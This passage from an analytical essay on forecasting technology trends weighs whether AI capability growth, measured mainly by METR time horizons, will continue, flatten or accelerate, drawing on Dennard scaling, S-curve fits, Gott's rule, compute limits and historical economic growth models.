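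This trend had depended on a regularity that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller:

1. The capacitance and the voltage both fall by a factor of 1.4, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
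2. The power per transistor changes by 1/1.4 × 1/1.4² × 1.4, so it halves.
3. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip gives off the same heat as before.

The second step failed in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current at very low voltages even when switched off, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much. At a constant voltage, the power per transistor stays the same, so twice as many transistors produce twice the heat. Chip makers responded by holding the clock speed nearly constant and putting several processors on each chip.

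Both trends ended at a physical limit that specialists could describe in advance. Both rates fell almost to zero rather than to the average for technologies, so a forecaster who expected ordinary mean reversion would also have been wrong. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing after 2004, so a forecaster who extrapolated "progress in chips" could have been right or wrong depending on the measure they picked.

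Rates of improvement can also rise. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (2015) examined eight energy-related technologies and found that in five of them, including solar installations and compact fluorescent lamps, costs began to fall by a larger percentage with each doubling of production. It links each change to programmes that promoted the technology.

### Sudden jumps

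Some technologies advance so suddenly that no earlier trend is a useful guide. The research group AI Impacts searched for such cases and published its results in 2020. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been growing by one unit a year and then rose by 50 at once, the jump counted as 50 years of progress.

The group looked at nearly 40 trends and found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. One was the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858. Before that, messages took more than a week to cross by ship. Another was the atomic bomb, which released thousands of times as much energy as the same weight of ordinary explosive. The group also found 53 events that were smaller or less clear.

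These numbers overstate how often jumps happen. The researchers collected cases from their own knowledge, searches and other people's suggestions, and many cases made the list because somebody already suspected a jump. The count also depends on what one measures. The 1858 cable was a huge jump in the record speed of a message, but it failed within weeks and made little difference to people who wanted to send one. The study is good evidence that jumps of a century or more can happen, but weak evidence about how likely one is in a given technology and year.

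### Do the records favour successes?

One objection to the hindcasts is that only successful technologies leave long records. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which rules out most that failed early. Lafond and colleagues took their data from examples in earlier research, and warn that their sample is probably strongly biased.

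Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize, because their costs had not fallen significantly. They applied this test to each technology's full record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Their results held when they removed a random half of the technologies, but that check can't show how including the missing failures would have changed the results.

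The sample is also lopsided toward chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Many of their records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end in about that year, just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making many chemicals.

The missing failures are a smaller problem for AI than for an untried invention. The hindcasts don't help a forecaster pick which new inventions will take off, and people do that badly. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looked at the breakthrough technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked in advance and judged those picks to be poor forecasts. The hindcasts are much better evidence about a technology that has been in production for years and whose cost is still falling, and AI is such a technology.

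The small number of very fast technologies is a bigger problem. Only five of the 53 technologies had a drift below −0.3: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The next fastest, polyester fibre, had a drift of −0.12. Four of the five are electronic hardware. The fifth, DNA sequencing, has only 13 years of data, and its yearly shocks are almost as large as its drift. So the evidence that technologies keep their own pace is strong for rates of 5% or 10% a year, but for rates as high as those in AI it comes from a handful of cases, mostly in one industry.

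## Can AI's current trends be told apart from curves about to flatten?

Few earlier technologies improved as fast as AI, so a forecaster has to look for signs of flattening in data on AI itself. These data cover both developers' inputs, such as computing power and money, and what the systems can do.

### Computing power, money and better algorithms

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. The cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, with an uncertainty interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year, though the interval for the halving time is wide, at 5 to 14 months.

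Computation grows 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8 times, so their product, which researchers call effective compute, grows roughly 13 times a year. Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency alone widens that estimate to a range of 8 to 24 times.

These series measure effort, which can keep growing while results level off. The size of the largest training run also reflects less of that effort than it used to, because developers now use much of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.

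### How METR turns ability into hours

The best-known series for results is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If too few people succeed, an expert estimates the length.
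2. The AI system attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the result.
3. METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic one. If p is the chance of success and t the task's length, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where α reflects the system's ability and β says how quickly success falls with length. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.57, so doubling the length of a task cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%.

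The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself works, and it doesn't mean that the AI succeeds half the time on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The measured trend

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives most of the doubling times below. The last row is METR's estimate after it added two models in February 2026, as reported by the blog *AGI Progress Journal*.

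| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | old | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | old | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6× |
| Since 2023 | new | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | new | 89 days | none given | 17× |
| Since 2023, to February 2026 | new | 123 days | 100–149 | 7.9× |

Through early 2026 the line showed no sign of flattening and, if anything, had steepened. But the table also shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on the starting year and the tasks. Changing the task set alone raised the estimate for growth since 2023 from 4.6× to 6.9× a year.

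The doubling time is much less sensitive to errors in the human completion times than the horizons themselves are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post from late November 2026, redid the analysis treating those times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the humans' failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, but the blogger lacked the data to test this.

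A single estimate of a model's time horizon deserves little trust. METR (2026) put the error at about a factor of two in each direction and saw no point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It also reported that fixing a modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimates rest on few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 2025 set had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, which decided the scores of the newest models. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them.

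By 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a result of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, noted that this early version was noticeably less capable than the one Anthropic released in April. The last public point on the old plot is therefore imprecise and probably too low.

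METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America summarises the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that progress was weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

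Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring. A trend measured on such tasks can stay straight for years while AI lags well behind on other work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, a lag of about two years at a four-month doubling time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of human testers is small and biased.

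Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also shows no slowdown up to spring 2026. The best score rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 150.3 in early October and 158.6 in early March 2026. It rose nearly twice as fast in the second period as in the first, although each score is uncertain by about two points.

### Does the ruler stay straight?

How fast the trend on METR's plot rises, and whether it bends, also depends on how task length relates to difficulty. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, fitting this relationship to the data instead. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon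 to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

This doesn't undo the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's underlying ability directly, and the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The straight-line assumption happens to make METR's figures a good measure of ability, even where they are poor estimates of a time horizon.

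The current tasks end at about 30 hours, and beyond that difficulty could rise much faster or much more slowly with task length. If it rose faster, the horizon would flatten while ability kept growing at the old pace, and a forecaster would see an S-curve caused by the tasks, not by a slowdown in AI. If it rose more slowly, horizons would rise sharply without any unusual progress in AI.

### Why the early part of an S-curve looks exponential

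Suppose that the measurements were perfect. An exponential and a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, can be written with the same three numbers:

exponential = L × e^(r(t − t₀))

logistic = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling of the logistic curve, r its early growth rate and t₀ the date of its inflection point, when it has reached half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is enormous, so the 1 beside it makes no difference and the two formulas give the same number. Dividing the second by the first gives 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))), which shows how the gap opens:

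| Doublings left before the inflection | Logistic curve's shortfall below the exponential |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

The growth rate of a logistic curve is r × (1 − level/L), so each percentage in the right-hand column is also the share of the ceiling L that the curve has reached and the share by which its growth rate has fallen from r.

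If the doubling time is four months, the horizon doubles three times a year, so a forecaster one year before the inflection would have to detect an 11% shortfall in readings that can each be wrong by a factor of two. Combining many readings reduces the error, but not by enough to detect the shortfall. If the horizon is 12 hours and the true ceiling is only 100 hours, growth has already slowed by 12%. That lengthens a doubling time of 131 days to 149, which is well inside METR's interval of 107 to 161 days. If the ceiling were 10,000 hours, the doubling time would have lengthened by only a few hours.

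METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve because, with only the left side to go on, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's task results: an exponential, two that can grow faster than exponentially and one that levels off. All four fit the past about equally well. On average, the exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the two faster curves reached it about eight to ten months earlier, while the curve that levels off almost never reached it.

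### A fitted curve that bent in June 2025

In early February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the curve of AI progress had already begun to flatten. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, and its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

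The gap comes mostly from measuring errors in squared minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Predicting twice the true horizon adds 16 squared minutes of error for a 4-minute model but almost 30,000 for a 173-minute model, so the newest models dominate the total. Refitting METR's straight line to the published horizons of the 15 models gives an error close to 340, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the last four (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), which all did better than the line predicted. The exponential scored badly because progress had sped up, which is a poor reason to expect a plateau.

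Measuring errors in minutes also obscures how poorly the S-curve fits the earlier years. A logistic curve with this inflection point, steep enough to pass through the 2025 models, gives GPT-4 a horizon of around ten seconds, while METR's figure was about five minutes. This factor of 30 is a large error on a logarithmic scale, but it adds only about 2 to the mean squared error when horizons are measured in minutes.

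Ge and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They say that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it and that their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and they call it unfair to compare errors between models fitted in different ways. Their results for a more flexible exponential, which becomes METR's plain one when one parameter is zero, show the unfairness. If both were fitted to the same target, the flexible version would match the data at least as well as the plain one, but its error was 2,875, more than eight times as large. Their stated aim was to show that a plateau is plausible and that forecasts of endless exponential growth are fragile.

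A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's figures were 94 minutes for the best model of April 2025 and 109 minutes for the best of July, so an inflection in early June puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes. By 19 December 2025, METR had already listed Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, at 289 minutes. That single reading is weak evidence against that ceiling, since its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

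On 5 February, the date printed on the preprint, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says these releases debunked the paper "in real time". Two weeks after the releases, METR published its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the bottom of the estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, is above the implied ceiling, though part of that difference could come from METR's new task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

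The slow exponential fared no better than the S-curve. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from the same 15 models gives a horizon of about three hours for February 2026. The faster trend since 2023 came close, giving about nine hours if the horizon doubled every 131 days from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new tasks. So the replies to Ge and colleagues are right that the curve had not flattened, though the horizon grew faster than the seven-month trend.

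### Can S-curves add up to a straight line?

Ge and colleagues also explain why progress could look exponential and still stop. They treat AI ability as the product of two technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. One is the base model, which improves with more data and computation. The other is reasoning, the ability of models since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to work through a problem at length before answering. In their fit, the base model's curve reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve reaches its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

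They also prove a theorem about many such technologies. Write σ(x) for the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and multiply k of them with inflection points spaced α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

For α of at least 2, the theorem gives upper and lower limits on f in three periods. Before the first curve begins to bend, f grows like e^(kx). Between the first inflection and the last, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). After the last, f stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

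Under the formula, growth slows in steps throughout the middle period, although it is often assumed to stay exponential until the final bend. On a logarithmic scale the product of logistic curves becomes a sum, and each curve adds about 1 to the growth rate before its inflection and about 0 after it. The total growth rate is therefore roughly the number of curves that haven't bent yet, so with four technologies it falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0. Ge and colleagues mention that the base of the exponential shrinks.

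A product of this kind can also never speed up, because the growth rate of each factor only falls. METR's trend did speed up after 2023, so the theorem's formula can't describe it. The model they fitted to the data avoids the problem by a different construction:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here reasoning is a logistic curve that starts near zero, so the bracket starts near 1 and has almost no effect. It then rises and levels off at 1 + γ₂. Growth accelerates while the bracket is rising.

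This second construction can produce a long straight line. Suppose a new technique arrives every 16 months and each eventually multiplies the horizon by 16, which is four doublings. The horizon then doubles every four months on average, with some waviness, as long as new techniques keep coming. When they stop, growth continues only until the latest one has had its full effect. The electronic components that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied improved in similar bursts.

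A plateau forecast from stacked S-curves is therefore a forecast that no new technique will arrive in time. Curve fitting can't test that, and Ge and colleagues leave the question to people who know the technology. Their own projection now looks too low. It closely follows an exponential that reaches a time horizon of only about five hours by July 2026, which Opus 4.6 had passed in February. METR's November update, its first new plot from the period when the projection was supposed to diverge from the exponential, still shows exponential gains on checkable tasks.

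*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates growth at about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. For example, a developer that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning could increase that spending 50-fold by moving money from elsewhere. Once the share reaches 50%, further large increases require a bigger total budget. Growth would then slow to the pace that total spending allows, but it wouldn't stop. The evidence through November doesn't show this slowdown, but the predicted period hasn't passed.

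### Faster than exponential

The shrinking doubling times in METR's table suggest the opposite possibility, that the line on the logarithmic scale curves upward. The simplest version adds a squared term:

log(horizon) = a + b × t + c × t²

If c is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Moss's fit of this form reaches a horizon of 125 years in about December 2029, while the plain exponential reaches it in July 2032. He also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. The data barely moved his estimate of that date from his starting assumption, so they contained almost no information about it.

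The past data justify giving accelerating curves only a little extra weight in a forecast. Most of the curvature comes from one change, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and two straight lines joined at that point fit as well by eye as a smooth bend does. The two fits lead to very different forecasts, because only the smooth bend keeps accelerating. When Moss added the models from before 2023, a single smooth trend struggled to fit that kink. A METR researcher who replied to him guessed that the best fits for the whole period since 2019 would be an exponential or something only slightly faster.

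Early results also fell short of a well-known faster forecast. One reader in tdo's thread read a chart in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, as showing the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August, and METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was about 42 minutes.

Defenders of the faster curves rely mainly on conceptual arguments. One is that skills for managing long work carry over, so someone who can run a one-year project has little left to learn before running a two-year one, and later doublings should come more easily. Another is that an AI better than people at everything could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. The trend would have to reach infinity by a finite date, which no exponential can do.

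The second argument is wrong about what METR measures. A horizon depends on how often the AI succeeds, not on how it compares with people. Long projects have more places to go wrong, so an AI that beats every human could still fail half the tasks of some very great length, and that length would be its horizon. The first argument is harder to dismiss, but it is also hard to check. Long projects might need skills that short ones don't, and they give feedback slowly, which makes it hard to train on them with reinforcement learning.

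The better reason to expect acceleration is AI speeding up its own research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That would be a new cause of progress, and a curve fitted to years when its effect was small or absent can't measure it.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

If the shape of the data can't settle the matter, a forecaster can fall back on the trend's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 for anything whose causes are unknown. Suppose that a trend is T years old and that now is a random moment in its life. Then the share of its life that has already gone by is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend has more than t years left exactly when that share is below T/(T + t), so

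chance of lasting t more years = T / (T + t)

Gott's favourite example was the Berlin Wall. He saw it in 1969, when it was eight years old, and his rule gave an even chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures, and the philosopher Toby Ord has examined the conditions under which it holds. It doesn't require trends to become more robust with age. Suppose a trend has the same small chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is and all values are equally plausible at the start. Each year the trend survives makes the larger values less likely. Averaging over the updated probabilities again gives T/(T + t) as the chance that a trend that has lasted T years will last another t years. This result is closely related to the 1/(N + 2) estimate of the chance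 that an event will happen on the next trial after N trials without it.

METR's series begins with GPT-2 in February 2019, so the trend is almost eight years old. At eight years, the rule implies an 89% chance that the trend lasts at least one more year, a 67% chance of four more (8/12) and an even chance of eight more.

The forecast depends on which trend the forecaster uses. The doubling time since 2019 was about seven months, and four years at that pace would multiply the horizon by roughly 120, from 16 hours to about a year of full-time work. The faster trend since the start of 2024 is only about three years old, so under the rule it has a 43% chance of lasting four more years. If it did, the horizon would double twelve times, from 16 hours to over 30 working years. For either trend, the rule covers only whether it ends, and a trend can end by speeding up, as the seven-month one arguably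 did.

Gott's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful for AI. METR published the trend in March 2025, after it had become striking, and people pay the most attention to a trend when it is most remarkable. The same selection problem explains why companies singled out for an exceptional year are often ordinary the next.

### What known limits do to the odds

Gott's rule is meant for cases where we know only a trend's age, but forecasters also know a fair amount about the inputs to AI progress. The cost of the largest training runs, for example, has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and the rule gives a ten-year-old trend an even chance of lasting ten more years. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the most expensive runs would pass $1 billion in 2027. If costs kept growing at 2.4 times a year from there, a single run would cost $14 billion in 2030, $190 billion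 in 2033 and about $2.6 trillion in 2036, which is over 2% of today's world economy. The trend is therefore less likely than not to last until 2036.

Spending has more room to grow in the next few years. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $131 billion a year in October 2026, and it is still growing, so a $14 billion training run in 2030 looks affordable. But experiments, staff and serving customers cost more than the final training run, and OpenAI already expects to burn $45 billion this year.

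The evidence from physical limits is similar. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be in 2030 if each constraint acted alone. The table gives its ranges as multiples of the computation used to train GPT-4, taken as 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030, relative to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- |
| Electric power, with the run spread over several sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
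| Supply of advanced chips | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Training data, including images and video | 3,000 to 10 million times |

Overall, Epoch AI judged that a training run about 10,000 times GPT-4's size would probably be feasible. It would draw several gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce, and require an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. These estimates are more than two years old, and their ranges are wide enough that newer estimates could differ considerably and still fall within them.

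If the trend continues, the largest training run would exceed that by 2030. GPT-4 finished training in 2022. Seven years of fourfold annual growth would make the largest run in 2029 about 16,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and fivefold growth would make it 78,000 times the size. Both are within the ranges for power and chips, though the second only barely. By 2031 the trend would require a run 260,000 to 2 million times the size of GPT-4's, more than either power or chips could support in 2030. Supply will keep growing after 2030, but it would have to grow as fast as the trend, and power stations and chip factories take years to build.

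Knowing about these limits changes the odds from Gott's rule. Computing growth is less likely to stop in the next year or so than the rule implies, because builders have already ordered much of the equipment. A stop in the early 2030s is much more likely than the rule implies, because the limits concentrate much of the risk around then, while the rule spreads it over many decades.

A limit on computing power also needn't flatten the trend. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and computing power stops growing while algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 2.8-fold a year instead of 13-fold, and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from four months to about ten. The horizon would still grow about 2.3-fold a year. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since researchers need computing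 power for their experiments, so the doubling time would probably be longer than ten months. A forecaster waiting for an S-curve to level off could miss this kind of bend, which on a logarithmic scale looks like a straight line followed by a less steep one.

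## How can the same history support both sceptics and accelerationists?

AI's record is too short to show how long its trends will last, so forecasters often turn to the much longer record of economic growth. Sceptics, who expect AI progress to slow to ordinary rates, point out that countries rarely grow fast for long. Accelerationists, who expect it to stay fast or speed up, point out that the world economy grows far faster today than it did in the Middle Ages or the Stone Age. Both are largely right about the past, but sceptics usually look at single countries over decades and accelerationists at the whole world over millennia, which leads to very different forecasts for AI.

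### Countries that grow fast usually slow down

In the early 2010s many forecasters expected China and India to keep growing rapidly for decades. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, the economists Pritchett and Summers (2014) argued that such forecasts ignored what had happened to other fast-growing countries. They calculated how well growth in output per person in one decade predicted growth in a later one, using data from 1950 onwards for up to 142 countries.

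| Decades compared | Correlation between growth rates |
| --- | --- |
| Neighbouring decades | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade in between | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Two decades in between | −0.02 and 0.15 |

By these figures, a country that grows five percentage points faster than average in one decade would probably grow about one and a half points faster in the next, losing about 70% of its lead. A company typically loses the same share of its lead in sales growth within a single year.

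The correlation also weakens as the gap between the decades gets longer, so luck can't be the whole explanation and the advantage probably fades over time. One likely cause is that a poor country can grow quickly by copying technology that rich countries already use, which gets harder as it catches up.

Pritchett and Summers also listed 28 episodes in which a country's output per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and seven were still going when the data ended. Slower growth followed 19 of the other 21, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, close to the world average. Some of this pattern comes from the method, because it picks out the dates when a country's growth changed most, and a large change from a rate that few countries ever reach will nearly always be a fall.

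Booms lasted longer than slumps. From 1980 to 2011, countries growing faster than the mean kept about 44% of their growth lead on average, while those growing slower kept about 7% of their growth deficit.

### The forecast for China

Pritchett and Summers used the past growth and income of other countries to predict China's. The table compares their forecast with simpler rules and with what happened, according to China's official statistics. Some economists think those statistics overstate growth.

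| Rule, starting from 2013 | Growth per person, 2013–2023 | Size of the economy in 2023 (2013 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth continues as in 2000–2010 | 9.7% a year | $23.6 trillion |
| Growth slows to 7% | 7.0% | $18.3 trillion |
| Typical reversion, with a bonus for poorer countries | 5.0% | $15.2 trillion |
| Growth falls straight to the world average | 2.0% | $11.4 trillion |
| Official record | about 5.6% | about $16 trillion |

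The forecast from typical reversion was about half a percentage point too low, and extrapolation was about four points too high. The reversion method predicts growth of 3.3% a year for the decade to 2033. China's official growth in 2024 was about 5%, but one year is weak evidence about a decade.

The International Monetary Fund did even better over a shorter period. In October 2013 it forecast that China's economy would grow 6.5% a year per person in 2014–2018, and Pritchett and Summers criticised its forecasts for assuming too much persistence. Growth was about 6.4% a year, according to official figures. The IMF's economists expected a slowdown, but they also used what they knew about China.

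The blog post *Regression to the Mean* (2014) asked what in the argument for mean reversion wouldn't have applied equally well in 1990, 1995 or 2000. This is a good objection. By 1991, China's output per person had grown 7.6% a year for fourteen years. A rule that keeps 0.3 of the lead over a 2% average would have predicted 3.7% a year from then on. Growth was actually 8.6% a year until 2010, much closer to an extrapolation of the earlier rate, and output per person ended up about 2.4 times as high as the rule implied.

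But China is famous because its growth lasted. Brazil grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980, but its output per person then hardly changed for 22 years. The same rule would have predicted growth of about 3% a year, which was too optimistic. In his 1961 economics textbook, Paul Samuelson gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s. Anyone who learned about growth only from China would make similar mistakes about most other countries.

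### Two centuries at under 2%

Rich countries at the technological frontier have grown much more steadily. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the economist David Roodman (2020) puts average American growth per person at 1.7% a year since 1820. That period includes railways, electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet. None of them raised the growth rate permanently, so a sceptic expects AI to raise it only modestly or temporarily, if at all.

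Extrapolation and mean reversion give similar forecasts for Denmark. Pritchett and Summers took Denmark's income per person in 1910, extended it to 2010 at the growth rate of around that time, 1.9% a year, and came within about 1% of the actual figure. That rate was already close to the long-run average, so mean reversion would have predicted little change in growth. Denmark's record therefore doesn't test what happens to a country, or a technology, that grows ten times as fast.

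The steady rate also has two interpretations. Electricity and computers may have made little difference to growth, or growth may have stayed near 2% only because inventions this important kept arriving. If the second is right, AI might be what keeps growth at 2% in the 2030s.

Some economists doubt that even a steady percentage is the right default. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and more capital don't explain, rises by roughly constant amounts across countries and periods, not constant percentages. If a productivity index starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows 2% in the first year but only 1% a year once it reaches 200, fifty years later. On this view, percentage growth slows as the economy gets richer, even if nothing goes wrong.

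### Growth over ten thousand years

A much longer record seems to show the opposite. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper from 1998 that he revised in 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described world output since two million BC as a series of growth modes, long periods that each have a roughly constant growth rate. He also included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. In his preferred version, each new mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before it:

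| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150× |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250× |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140× |

If another mode arrives with a speed-up like one of the earlier three, the new doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks (6.3 years divided by 140 to 250). Hanson found the timing harder to estimate. If the industrial mode lasts as long as earlier ones, measured by how much output grows, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Another method gives 2067 or 2075. In the later blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the change within a century or so. One reader replied that most people would have forgotten the forecast by the time anyone could check it.

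Three speed-ups are a very small sample, and one of them concerns brains rather than economies. The industrial mode is also behind the schedule implied by Hanson's formula. When a new mode draws level with the old one, the formula sets the growth rate at the average of the two modes' rates. For 2020 that gives about 5.7% a year, or a doubling every twelve or thirteen years, but the doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took about 19 years.

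Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The simpler version, which adds up four exponential curves, predicted 35-fold growth in world output by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted 22-fold growth. He concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of dates.

### One equation for the whole of history

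Roodman replaced the separate modes with a single rule:

growth rate = s × (size of the economy)^B

If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on the economy's size, and the economy grows exponentially. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman added random shocks to the model and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, which gave a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before.

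Doublings that keep getting shorter by a fixed proportion add up to a finite time. If the last one took 19 years, the next takes 13, then 9, then 6, and infinitely many of them fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, earlier partly because it predicts faster growth than the world has had recently. His colleague Tom Davidson calculated in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of world growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

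Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, but in his plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he takes the model's prediction of it as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could take off or collapse. He also thinks the model deserves some respect because ordinary growth theory leads to it.

Ideas make the difference because everyone can use the same idea at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output.

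1. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double its labour, capital and skills. This is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles.
2. It also doubles its technology, so each worker and machine produces twice as much. Output is now 4.
3. With four times the output, it can add four units of everything instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36.

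Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Roodman argues that standard models produce steady growth instead of this acceleration only because economists assume that technology and population grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

### Two objections to the long view

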